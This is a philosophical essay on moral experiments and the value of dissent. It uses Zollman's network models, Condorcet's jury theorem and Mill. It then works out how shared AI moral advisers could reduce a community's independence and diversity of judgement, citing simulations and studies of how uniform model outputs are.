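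Trying out a moral reform also changes the people who judge it. Fuerstein notes in *Democratic Experiments* that the public often comes to approve of a reform after it is made. American courts ordered schools to desegregate in 1954 against massive opposition, which faded only over many years. Same-sex marriage gained broad support in the United States only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. Fuerstein follows the philosopher John Dewey, who treated moral beliefs as hypotheses to test by acting on them. Fuerstein thinks institutions shape the relationships through which we learn to respond to other people's concerns, so changing institutions can improve our moral feelings in a way that argument cannot.

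Unlike a drug trial, which does not change what counts as being cured, a moral reform may change the standards people use to judge it. If people come to approve of whatever they are used to, their approval after a reform is not evidence that it was right. But this does not always happen, since Americans repealed the national ban on alcohol after living under it for thirteen years. So approval can be informative, and it would be more so if people who had lived under both arrangements preferred the same one, regardless of which they had lived under first.

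Fuerstein's explanation also fits the case of hens poorly. White and black children met in desegregated schools, and many people discovered that a friend or relative was gay. But a shopper meets barn hens no more often than caged ones, so changing how farmers keep hens will do little to change her feelings unless she goes to see them.

### Hard questions and questions without feedback

Zollman's result is strongest when evidence is scarce and misleading. Moral feedback is slow and ambiguous, so his argument may apply especially strongly to ethics, or the feedback might be so poor that the model does not apply at all.

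Suppose each result of a trial favours the better practice with probability *q*, and everyone knows *q*. Someone begins undecided and updates by Bayes's theorem until she is 95% sure that the better practice is better. If *q* is 0.6, she needs eight more favourable results than unfavourable ones, which takes 40 results on average. If *q* is 0.51, she needs a lead of 74, which takes about 3,700 results on average. If *q* is 0.5, she learns nothing from any number of results.

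If one result requires ten years of experience in one country, the world could easily produce 40, but 200 countries would need about 185 years to produce 3,700. So a hard question differs only in degree from a question without feedback, and a question can become hopeless in practice well before *q* reaches 0.5.

Early failures become more dangerous towards the difficult end of that scale. Zollman's four researchers, for whom *q* was 0.6, had a 44% chance of dropping the better treatment if they shared all their results. If *q* were 0.51 and they still gave up once unfavourable results outnumbered favourable ones by two, the chance would be (0.49/0.51)², or 92%. People who knew how little each result showed would wait longer before giving up, but voters often judge a reform by its first few years. For questions like this, ambiguous feedback does strengthen Zollman's argument for keeping rival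 practices going.

Bias, unlike noise, does not average out over many results. Suppose an unbiased observer would find that 60% of results favour barns, but shoppers dislike paying more for eggs, so only 45% seem to them to favour barns. As results accumulate, the shoppers will become more certain that cages are better, and keeping both practices going only delays this mistake. Popper and Hänni accept that shared errors of this kind limit what moral experiments can teach.

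A judge who does not share the shoppers' bias, such as a person who never eats eggs, would help them, though she may have the opposite bias. For a similar reason, Anderson wanted the people a rule harms to resist it. This benefit comes from diversity in who judges the results. Zollman's model cannot represent it, because the diversity in his model is in which options people try, and everyone reads a result in the same way.

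The models therefore transfer best to the factual parts of a moral question, where shared bias is easier to detect because people can, for example, count broken bones. They also transfer to moral verdicts if people's errors are mostly independent. They fail where nearly everyone has the same reason to misjudge, as may well be true of how we treat animals, since most people eat them.

### Realists, constructivists and sceptics

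A moral realist can accept the common target, because she can say that two of the three voters have the wrong standard. But she has to defend the claim that verdicts after a trial tend towards the moral facts. Some realists, who believe that people can perceive moral properties or that careful intuitions are usually reliable, can accept the transfer with the reservation about shared bias. A realist who thinks moral truths can be known only through pure reasoning should expect trials to prompt better reasoning but not to settle anything.

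For a constructivist, a trial can provide more direct evidence. On her view, the correct rule is one that nobody affected could reasonably reject, so it helps to see how people who live under a rule respond to it, including whether they dissent. But hens cannot reject a rule, so either somebody has to speak for them or the constructivist has to leave them out. That decision may settle whether cages are acceptable before the trial begins, and no result of the trial can correct it.

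Sceptics who deny that there are moral truths can still learn from trials. Popper and Hänni suggest that they may see themselves as finding out what they care about. But the community gains much less from this than in Zollman's model, where every doctor can learn about the same drug from one doctor's results. If I visit a battery shed and find that I care about hens, you learn only that you might feel the same way. A sceptic who allows moral truths but thinks nobody can know them should deny that the models apply to moral verdicts, because she thinks no result makes one verdict more probable than another.

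### Who pays for the trial

Popper and Hänni calculate the value of moral information in a case about eating animals. A woman with 10,000 days to live considers two moral theories equally likely. On the theory that counts animals' interests, a day as a vegan is worth 100 and a day of eating meat is worth 0. On the theory that counts only people, a day as a vegan is worth 100 and a day of eating meat is worth 200. She flips a coin each day to decide whether to eat vegan or eat meat. On day *T* she can take a class in butchering and cooking a chicken, after which, by assumption, she will know which theory is true.

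Knowing the truth raises the average value of her day from 50 to 100 on one theory and from 150 to 200 on the other, so she gains 50 a day either way. (Popper and Hänni's draft gives the gain as 100 a day, apparently by mistake.) The class is worth paying for if it costs less than 50 × (10,000 − *T*). On day 1,000 that limit is 450,000, and on day 9,000 it is 50,000. Moral information is worth more to people who get it early, and still more if others can use it too.

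They conclude that moral experiments, like exploration in science, are a public good. They want society to encourage these experiments, for instance by punishing moral pioneers less harshly for their mistakes.

Their example counts the woman's fee for the class but not the harm to the chicken, even under the theory that counts animals' interests. Including one chicken might not change the total much. But if that theory is true, the chicken is harmed for her education and gets nothing in return. Popper and Hänni discuss the general objection that it is wrong to harm someone now in order to act better later. They answer that a person who refuses to experiment allows herself to do more harm in future, and that she can seek out unfamiliar situations without setting out to do wrong. Someone who thinks the chicken has a right not to be used this way will not accept the first answer, because the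 harm falls on a different animal from those the woman may later spare.

Many moral dissenters avoid the problem because they ask people to do less of something. Someone who gives up meat bears nearly all the burden herself, and others can learn from her whether it is possible to live well without it. She does not break Mill's rule against injuring others. A trial of harsher treatment, such as smaller cages or longer prison sentences, is much harder to justify because someone else bears the burden.

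However, refusing to try anything new can also do harm. If cages are wrong, the existing practice harms hens every day. Zollman's doctors also put others at risk, since each prescribes her patients the drug she believes in. But a patient can refuse the drug, and it is meant to help her. A hen cannot refuse the cage, and even a farmer who sincerely believes that cages are acceptable does not use them for the hen's benefit.

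### If disagreement should last

Kitcher and Zollman both assume that inquiry should end with everyone accepting the same answer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption for morality in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Their paper is about how AI systems should behave among people who disagree, and they think much work on that question depends on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics.

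They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. They point out that some disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, not shared values. Trying to put one correct morality into practice also risks coercing everyone who holds a different one.

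Their evidence does not show that moral disagreement is permanent. Someone in 1750 could have used similar evidence to argue that disagreement about slavery was permanent. But eventual agreement would not show that people had found the truth, since they might only have become more alike. Leibo and colleagues say it is better to study whether humanity's long conversation leads towards truth than to assume it does, which seems fair. They also distinguish disagreements that better information and discussion may settle from those that come from incompatible values.

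If the three voters disagree because their values are incompatible, transient diversity is no longer an ideal for them. Zollman counts a run in which people never agree as a failure, but for these voters it may be the best possible outcome. Their disagreement would need some other defence, such as fairness or peace, because it is not leading the whole community towards one answer. Dissent about facts would still be useful within each camp. For example, the voter who wants hens to suffer less needs to know whether hens break more bones in barns than in cages.

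People can also agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) argues that political arrangements do not need reasons that everyone shares, because they are justified by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. This view, which he developed after his work with Weisberg on landscapes, fits that work well, since a society that has to keep searching should not fix its rules permanently. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, he makes the contract open to repeated revision and treats justice as a trajectory. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the book's agreements as temporary deals, which Muldoon expects people to find unacceptable eventually.

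The European rule on hens looks like such a deal, since larger cages are nobody's ideal. Page shows how such bargains can also lead a society to make more changes than any of its members would have made alone. Suppose one person wants to change A and B, another A and C, and a third A and D. If each gets what she asked for, the society changes all four. It may escape a low peak, but it may also make things worse, because nobody has judged the four changes together.

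Gaus expects many moral rules to remain local. He imagines that Alf, who belongs to a circle of vegetarians, gives in and eats foie gras. Alf has to answer to the other vegetarians but not to Gaus, who eats meat. People can leave or join such circles, and Gaus thinks this drives moral change. He accepts that everyone must share a few rules, for example about violence, but notes that even these can change if some people interpret them more strictly. When he was a boy, a mother could smack her child in a supermarket and hardly anyone would notice. Parents who disliked this did not have to reject the rule against violence towards children, because they could argue that smacking broke it. Opponents of cages can likewise argue that cages break the rule against needless cruelty, which almost everyone accepts.

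Letting separate circles decide a question for themselves is a good solution when it affects only their members. But the geese that farmers force-feed to make foie gras belong to no circle. If geese have moral claims, letting each circle decide denies those claims, but if they have none, a ban restricts what people eat for no good reason. The law has to either allow force-feeding or ban it while people still disagree about which is right.

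## 2018 to 2026: what one shared adviser does to a community's search for truth

A shopper who objects to battery cages may still buy the wrong eggs, because she has no time to find out how each farm keeps its hens. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, use examples like this to argue for software that gives moral advice. The user enters her values, and the software gathers the facts, compares her options and recommends the one that fits those values best.

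They took the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an "ideal observer" who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but this adviser's answers would depend on the principles each user supplies. If a user can't state her principles, the software could ask her about particular cases and work out rules from her replies. A Catholic could choose a version prepared by Catholic experts. A panel of moral experts would also set limits, so that no version recommended killing or stealing.

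Such an adviser would correct people's factual mistakes but leave most of their moral disagreements alone. The three voters who disagreed about cages would get three different answers. A user might also learn something about her own principles. If she asked for utilitarian advice and the answer was to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third, or conclude that she wasn't a utilitarian.

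Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that an adviser that only applies the user's principles may become an echo chamber for them. If the designers exclude the worst principles, they have to make a moral judgement about which ones those are. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that people hold some of them without realising it, so advice based on a fixed list of values may not suit the user.

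Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this kind of adviser leaves its user too passive. They are even more opposed to machines that would make moral decisions for people. One of their objections, which comes from Mill, is that moral progress needs dissent, and nobody can challenge a machine's morality if there are no other proposals.

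Their alternative is software that asks questions, as Socrates did. The user gives her own answer first. The software then checks her facts, points out unclear terms and fallacies, and warns her if she is too tired to think well, but she makes the final decision. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later developed the idea into a conversational program called SocrAI.

Even an adviser that only asks questions could push many people in the same direction. Lara and Deckers suggest that it should point out when a user's judgement is far from common sense or the law, so that the user reconsiders. Someone who agrees with common sense would get no prompt. This is useful if common sense is usually right, but in 1700 it would have prompted an opponent of slavery to reconsider and not a slave trader. *AI Moral Enhancement* also notes that this part of the design brings in moral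 content, although Lara and Deckers present it as neutral.

### Evidence or a verdict

Suppose thousands of families report how their parents fared after moving into a care home or staying in their own house, and the software shares all the reports with anyone who asks. The community then resembles Zollman's complete network. It runs the same risk of abandoning the better choice too soon if the two are nearly equal and the early reports happen to favor the worse one.

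Suppose the software gives everyone its own conclusion instead. In the earlier marble example, people would hear only "red", not that the group has drawn 39 blue marbles and 21 red ones. A conclusion on its own doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and it can seem better supported than it is. If a woman hears from her brother, a neighbour and a colleague that a care home would be best, she may think that three people have considered the question, when all three asked the same AI system.

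Most real advice includes both reasons and a conclusion, as the AI system's advice to the daughter did. But the more people rely on the system's conclusion, the more their opinions depend on a single judgement.

### 101 people and one adviser

A theorem that Condorcet, the French opponent of slavery, published in 1785 helps to show what this costs. It concerns a yes-or-no question on which each person has the same chance *p* of being right. If *p* is more than one half and people's answers are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of people *n*, that chance is the sum of

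C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Three people who are each right two times in three have a majority that is right 20 times in 27, compared with 18 in 27 for each of them alone. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this its main metaphysical assumption, and a sceptic about moral truth will reject it for moral questions. Communities also seldom vote on such questions, but the majority can stand for prevailing opinion, which affects what laws people pass and what they expect of their neighbours.

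The 101 people now get an adviser that is right 90% of the time. On each question, each person follows it with probability *q* and otherwise judges for herself.

| Chance of following the adviser | Each person is right | The majority is right | Share of people who are right when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 97.9% | 60% |
| 5% | 61.5% | 98.6% | 57% |
| 10% | 63% | 97.7% | 54% |
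| one sixth | 65% | 95.0% | 50% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 91.6% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 90.0% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 90.0% | 0 |

Each person does better the more she follows the adviser, so nobody has a personal reason to stop. The majority becomes slightly more accurate if people follow the adviser very occasionally, and less accurate if they follow it often. When the adviser is wrong, the share of people who are right is 0.6 × (1 − *q*), which falls below one half once *q* is more than one sixth. Beyond that point, a majority usually shares the adviser's mistakes. If people are right with probability *p* by themselves, the limit is 1 − 1/(2*p*). People who are right 70% of the time, like the daughter in the first example, can therefore follow the adviser on up to two questions in seven before a majority usually shares its mistakes.

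The last column is less alarming for a large community than for a small one. Even if people follow the adviser 90% of the time, 6% of them are right when it is wrong, which in a town of 10,000 is 600 people who could argue with the rest.

The figure of 97.9% also overstates how often the majority would be right in a community without an AI adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's answers are rarely independent, even when nobody influences anyone else, because they share evidence, language and ways of thinking. Suppose the 101 people already follow a newspaper half the time, and the newspaper is right 80% of the time. Their majority is then right about 80% of the time. If they replace the newspaper with the AI adviser, their majority is right 90% of the time. A shared adviser's effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on what it replaces.

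### Choosing when to defer

The table assumes that people choose at random when to follow the adviser, but they might choose better than that. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) argues that people can defer to an opinion leader and still be right independently of one another, so that deference helps the group as well as its members. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. If one voter is right, the other's chance of being right is still 60%.

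Estlund's condition is that voters must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader, provided that the leader and voters are each right at least half the time and the voters agree with him at least half the time. He imagines someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time and she chooses at random when to agree, she will be right only 58% of the time. To meet the condition, she has to be right at least 70% of the time, which requires noticing some of the newspaper's mistakes.

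When a leader is right, voters who agree with him are also right, so the condition depends on what they do when he is wrong. It requires them to reject his mistakes at least as often as they accept them. People who follow the AI adviser at random with probability *q* stop meeting this condition when *q* exceeds one sixth, and their majority starts to share the adviser's mistakes at the same point.

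But meeting the condition does not guarantee independence. Estlund gives a second example in which the voters are supposed to be independent of each other when the leader is right, when he is wrong, and overall. His figures do not quite achieve this, because when the leader is wrong, each voter has a 50% chance of being right, but only a 47.5% chance if the other voter is right. No figures could make the voters independent in all three cases if they are more often right when the leader is right. Learning that one voter was right would make it more likely that the leader was right, and therefore that the other voter was too.

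A community can do well without complete independence. Suppose each of the 101 people follows the AI adviser on 80% of the questions it gets right but only 10% of those it gets wrong, and judges the rest for herself. Each person is then right about 88% of the time, nearly as often as the adviser, and the majority is still right about 98% of the time.

This would be an excellent result, but it requires people to recognise most of the adviser's mistakes. A doctor may notice that a recommended dose is ten times too high, but a moral mistake that fits what everyone already believes is much harder to notice. Lara and Deckers have the right aim, because an assistant that teaches people to examine arguments could help them judge when its own advice is bad.

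### When most people are wrong

The results are very different if each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that a widespread moral bias reduces each person's reliability to 40%. The majority is then right only about 2% of the time, because adding more people makes the majority more likely to share the common mistake. If everyone always follows the adviser, the majority is right 90% of the time. It is also right 90% of the time if people follow the adviser half the time, and 76% of the time if they follow it a quarter of the time.

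Ethics probably includes both kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in judgement generally, people may be right more often than not over a wide range of questions and still usually be wrong when the evidence is misleading. The entry therefore rejects the idea that a huge majority is almost infallible. It suggests the weaker assumption that people's reliability is, for instance, 60% at least as often as it is 40%.

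Suppose each person has a 40% chance of being right on some moral questions (the biased ones) and a 60% chance on the rest. Without an adviser, the majority in a very large community gets nearly all the biased questions wrong and nearly all the others right. An adviser that is right 90% of the time on both kinds does better than that majority if more than 10% of the questions are biased. In a community of 101 people, the threshold is about 8%. Anyone who expects our descendants to condemn several things that most of us now accept has a good reason to want such an adviser.

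But the adviser would have to be right where most people are wrong, and AI systems learn a great deal from what people have written. A system that had learned from everything printed in Europe by 1700 would probably have accepted slavery. Suppose the adviser shares people's bias so strongly that it is right on only 10% of the biased questions. If everyone follows it, the majority is right on 10% of these questions, compared with 2% without it. But everyone is then wrong on the other 90%, where about 40 of the 101 people would otherwise have held the right view.

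A score that counts only whether the majority is right treats 40 dissenters in a group of 101 as no better than none. But 40 people can organise and persuade others, and many successful moral movements began with far fewer. An adviser that shares the common bias therefore does much more harm than this score suggests.

An adviser might also be less biased than its users, because it could learn from dissenters and from writers in many countries and periods, and could notice where people fail to apply principles they already accept. So the case for a shared adviser depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether it makes the same mistakes as everyone else. Nobody can measure that directly without already knowing which common moral opinions are mistaken.

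### A simulated community that asks for advice

The jury theorem treats every question separately, but a daughter deciding about a care home faces several decisions that affect one another, such as how near the home should be, how often she will visit and whether her father keeps his house. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates an adviser for problems of this kind, though its subject is scientific research.

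They used a type of rugged landscape called the NK model. A strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no decisions, and how much each decision contributes depends on *K* of the others. A strategy's quality is the average of these contributions. If *K* is 0, people can find the best strategy by settling each decision separately. Otherwise, they can get stuck. Suppose a research team can use an old or new computer model and an old or new animal test. The old model and old test together score 0.6, the new ones together score 0.9, and either mixture scores 0.3. A team that starts with the old ones, changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach 0.9, because either first change lowers its score to 0.3.

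Fazelpour and colleagues gave their 100 simulated agents 20 decisions, which allow about a million strategies. In their main results, each decision depended on nine others. The AI adviser could help with ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not with the other ten, such as how to involve patients. In some simulations, each decision depended only on the other nine in its half, so the problem split into two separate parts. In others, up to four of the nine decisions it depended on were in the other half.

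In each round, an agent had a 10% chance (20% in some simulations) of considering copying its most successful neighbour in the network. Otherwise, it either asked the AI or tried changing one decision itself. Agents could change only five, ten or fifteen decisions on their own, depending on the simulation. They adopted a change only if it improved their score, and every attempt used up a round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared the results with those of identical communities that had no AI.

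The basic adviser gave every agent the same recommendation, to copy the ten relevant decisions of whichever agent was doing best in the whole community. The recommendation was based on a real success but left out the circumstances that had made those decisions work. Similarly, a daughter might copy a family whose father is happy in a care home without knowing that his children visit every day.

This uniform advice reduced diversity by about 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity by counting the decisions on which two agents differed, averaging that count over all pairs, and summing the averages over time. When the problem had two largely independent parts and agents used the adviser in moderation, communities with the adviser found better strategies than those without it, even though they lost more diversity on these problems than on others. When the parts depended more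 on each other, the adviser made little difference at best, and heavy use made their strategies worse.

Advice could also help at first and do harm later. In the first tenth of the rounds, communities with the adviser were well ahead of those without it. They were still slightly ahead at the end if agents could change only five decisions themselves, but often finished behind if agents could change fifteen. Capable communities had more to lose because their members would have explored much more had they not spent rounds asking for advice.

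Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes of this harm. Agents copied the current leader and settled on its strategy before anyone had found a better one, much as Zollman's inquirers settle too early. Agents also wasted rounds on advice that did not suit them and had less time to explore. Even an agent that rejected every recommendation could lose time this way.

### Random advice and personal advice

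An adviser could protect diversity by giving people different recommendations. Fazelpour and colleagues tested an adviser that recommended one of the ten most successful agents at random, instead of always recommending the best one. This preserved the adviser's benefits, even if agents used it heavily, as long as the problem split into two independent halves. But when the halves depended on each other, it was no better than uniform advice, because the decisions agents copied still did not fit their own.

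A personalised adviser worked much more widely, helping to some extent on every type of problem. It looked at all 20 of an agent's decisions and recommended the single change, among the ten decisions it could help with, that would most improve the agent's score. When agents used it sparingly, the community was as diverse as it would have been without AI, or slightly more so. Another version copied a whole set of ten decisions, as the uniform adviser did, but chose the set that best suited the agent who asked. It also did much better than uniform advice, which suggests that fitting advice to the agent's circumstances was the main reason for the improvement.

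When problems split cleanly into separate parts, random advice did slightly better than personalised advice. The personalised adviser led agents to the nearest peak, where they got stuck, and they learned nothing about one half of the problem from its advice about the other. It did better if it could recommend two changes at once, or if agents spent more of their own effort on the decisions it couldn't help with. With every adviser, communities did best at some moderate level of use and worse above that.

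The setup behind these results favours advice about as much as a simulation could, because the agents always know whether a recommendation has improved their score. Suppose six out of ten recommendations would each add a point and the other four would each subtract one. Someone who can check each recommendation accepts only the good ones and gains six points, while someone who cannot check accepts all ten and gains two. The daughter is closer to the second case, since she may never find out whether moving her father was right. Fazelpour and colleagues accept that bad advice would probably do far more harm to real scientists than to their simulated agents.

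The personalised adviser also has exact information about how each change would affect the agent's score. Fazelpour and colleagues tried a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse, but agents could still reject the bad recommendations. The agents also have no mistaken beliefs for the adviser to reinforce, so the simulation cannot show whether personalised advice would make people more biased or divided. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as an endorsement of personalisation.

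Personal advice can mean two things in ethics. An adviser might take account of the daughter's circumstances, such as how far away she lives and what her father wants. This is close to what the simulated adviser did, since all the agents were trying to climb the same landscape. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would also take account of her values, and so would judge the outcome by her standards. Such advice will help her live up to sound values, but it will also help her act more efficiently on badly mistaken ones. Her community would remain diverse, but its members would be no closer to finding out who was right.

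### Several advisers

A community could use several advisers instead of making one give varied answers. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely to make breakthroughs than a single very capable agent. They think such teams would explore more possibilities, avoid agreeing too soon, and let some members be bold while others are careful. They base this mainly on research about human groups, including the work of Kitcher and Zollman, and argue that nothing in that research depends on the inquirers being human.

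That seems right about the mathematics, but the doubts about the models also apply to teams of AI agents. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on Hong and Page's theorem and on the history of ulcer research, both of which critics have challenged. They are also writing about discovery, where someone can usually test the team's proposals. They report no experiment that compares a diverse team with a single AI model.

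Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, did compare different numbers of models. They studied what happens when language models learn from text that other language models wrote. This could easily happen with moral advice, if people publish opinions they got from an AI system and its successors learn from them. Hodel and West divided the same collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, the models produced new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models again. They repeated this process for ten rounds.

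Hodel and West then measured how well the models predicted real text. A single model did best at first, since it had learned from the whole collection, but it soon got worse. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. Sixteen models started badly, because each had so little text to learn from, but improved with time. A single model declined even more when they used larger models and more text. Diversity still helped when they replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round.

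This is evidence that several models can preserve something that one model loses, but the experiment was far from a test of moral advice. Its larger models had only about 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, whereas Hodel and West estimate that leading systems have around a trillion or more. The models were also predicting the next words of an encyclopedia, which is very different from giving good advice about a father who keeps falling.

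Several advisers help a community only if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are three, each right 90% of the time, and a third of the community follows each one. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three, and therefore most of the community, are right 97% of the time. With five such advisers, the figure is 99%. If three advisers instead make half of their mistakes together, the majority is right only 94% of the time, and adding more advisers of the same kind can never raise this above 95%.

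Nobody knows how independent the moral mistakes of real AI systems are. Hodel and West describe the outputs of today's large models as broadly similar. Galatolo and colleagues found large differences in how well open models reason about moral problems, but models of different quality can still make the same mistakes. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, also point out that companies might design AI advisers to serve their own interests. If several companies have the same interests, using all their products will not remove that bias.

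Erler and Müller also ask whether people will consult different advisers for different goals, such as health, money and morality, and then balance the answers. This might produce better decisions, but people would get a second opinion on the moral question only if they asked more than one adviser about it.

Even independent advisers would not remove the conflict between what is best for one person and what is best for the group. If there are three, the daughter does best to ask them all and accept the majority answer, which is right 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single adviser. But if everyone does this, nobody holds the right view on about 28 questions in every 1,000. If each person instead asks only one adviser, with each adviser consulted by someone, that number falls to one.

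## Whether advice that silences no one can still reduce dissent

Nobody silences anyone when the daughter asks an AI system about her father and takes its advice. Her brother can still object, and she can get the best case against the move from the same system within seconds. This is awkward for a follower of Mill, because Mill's charge of assuming infallibility does not clearly apply to an adviser that will argue either side on request.

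The charge of silencing could fit a worse adviser, such as one whose company trained it never to state the case for letting frail parents decide for themselves. Millions of people would then hear only one side from the source they consulted most, though, unlike under a ban, they could still find the other side in a library. An answer that leaves out an objection is hard to condemn, since every short answer leaves something out. A Millian who wants to show that such advice can still leave a community with fewer dissenters needs an argument that does not start from censorship.

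### Custom and social pressure

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill worries less about persecution than about people who never want anything unusual. It "does not occur to them to have any inclination" except for what is customary, so they have no other wishes to weigh against custom. Mill blames schooling, commerce and better transport, among other things, because people who once lived in different worlds now "read the same things, listen to the same things". None of these causes forbids anything, so on Mill's account a society can lose its dissenters without silencing them.

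Mill gives three reasons not to follow a custom just because it is a custom. The people who formed it may have had too little experience, or may have misinterpreted the experience they had. The custom may suit most people but not the person deciding whether to follow it. And even if it is good and suits her, she exercises no judgement if she follows it only because others do.

If an AI adviser replaces custom, the strength of the first reason depends on how often the adviser is right. The second is weaker than it was against custom, because an adviser can ask how far away she lives and whether her father is confused. The third applies fully if she defers, but not if she weighs the reasons herself. It concerns the effect on her mind, however, so a further step is needed to show that deferring makes it harder to find the truth. Mill supplies one by comparing mental and moral powers to muscles,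 which improve only with use. If he is right, people who seldom judge for themselves will become worse at noticing the adviser's mistakes. That is plausible, but Mill offers no evidence for it beyond the comparison.

An adviser stigmatises nobody, but it can give people a standard by which to blame each other. If the daughter ignores its advice and her father then falls at home, her relatives, who could have got the same advice from their phones, may call her negligent. If he declines in a care home, she can say that she did what the system recommended. Someone who expects to be judged like this has a reason to follow advice she privately doubts.

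### Copying a neighbour's answer

Hazlett (2016), in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief*, argues that beliefs formed without deference are good for society, even though people who insist on thinking for themselves can look selfish or vain. *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue* explains why with a story about hostages whom a villain will free only if they correctly answer a hard true-or-false problem in arithmetic. They agree to work separately and then compare answers. One of them, Elinor, finds mathematics dull and copies her neighbour's answer. Her answer is as likely to be right as his, but the group has one fewer check on its mistakes.

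Hazlett thinks voters are in the hostages' position. Almost any belief might affect how someone votes, so he does not limit the argument to beliefs about politics. He also accepts an exception from Estlund, that voters may follow someone who does not vote, provided they don't do so blindly.

Two strangers who consult the same AI adviser become dependent on each other in Hazlett's sense, even though the adviser doesn't vote. Hazlett measures one person's dependence on another by how much more likely she is to believe something if the other person believes it. Suppose the adviser answers "yes" to half of all questions and both strangers always follow it. Each believes "yes" half the time, but if one of them does, the other certainly does too. Whether the exception covers the adviser therefore depends on how well people notice its mistakes. In the jury example, they didn't notice them well enough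 once they followed the adviser at random more than one time in six.

Hazlett's second argument has no such exception. He imagines Testimonia, a city whose citizens take all their beliefs from an honest and all-knowing benefactor. They have universal suffrage and a free press, yet Hazlett calls their elections a sham because the benefactor decides every result. He thinks legitimate elections require arguments the citizens make and understand themselves. He also thinks free people normally disagree, so complete agreement suggests something has gone badly wrong.

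The Testimonians are never mistaken, so anything wrong with their city must be something other than error. Hazlett's second argument concerns legitimacy, and someone could accept it while rejecting every argument that dissent helps people find the truth. The legitimacy argument would also apply to an AI adviser that was right about everything.

### Priests, books and experts

People have always relied on others for moral guidance. A Victorian daughter might have asked her vicar, who would have relied on scripture and what other clergymen had taught him. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, rejects the ideal of the independent thinker, arguing that social animals need social virtues. Deferring is arguably even a duty sometimes, because people ought to reduce their risk of wronging others, and someone with better judgment can help them do that.

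In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy recommends improving the information around people so that it leads them to the truth. Simpson and Handfield (2025) reply in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* that deferring uncritically to authority is still irrational.

Hazlett defends only a preference for thinking for oneself when other things are equal, which never requires anyone to ignore an expert. He compares someone who asks a biologist whether whales evolved from land mammals with someone who asks her to show the anatomical evidence. Both learn from the biologist, but the second relies less on her word.

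Asking for evidence is a good habit, but it may not keep people independent of one another. Hazlett says that people convinced by an argument may still hold their beliefs independently. This is less likely if a million people hear the same argument from the same adviser, because each can judge it carefully and still overlook the same flaw.

The reply from history is right that deference is not new, but AI advice differs from the older kinds in two ways. First, the older advisers varied, so the vicar, the Catholic priest and the Methodist minister in one town might have given the daughter different advice. Second, an AI system answers her exact question, whereas the Bible, which millions consulted, does not mention care homes, so its readers had to interpret it and often quarrelled over how. But someone who used to hear only one priest may encounter more opinions by asking an AI system. Researchers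 would need to measure whether people's opinions become more alike.

### What the systems write

Much of the evidence that AI narrows what people think is about what AI systems write. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, wording the request in 200 ways for each topic. They then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

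The variety score is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. If a model makes four claims equally often, its score is 4. If it makes one of the four 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the score is about 2.6.

Newer models generally scored higher for variety than older ones, although one family, Qwen, did not improve. This is good news, since many researchers had expected variety to stay low or fall. But even the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, and large models gave less varied answers than small ones.

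These figures describe what a whole population could come across. One person reads a few search results rather than forty, and one answer from a model rather than two hundred. The score also counts false claims, so a source can score higher by making more kinds of mistakes.

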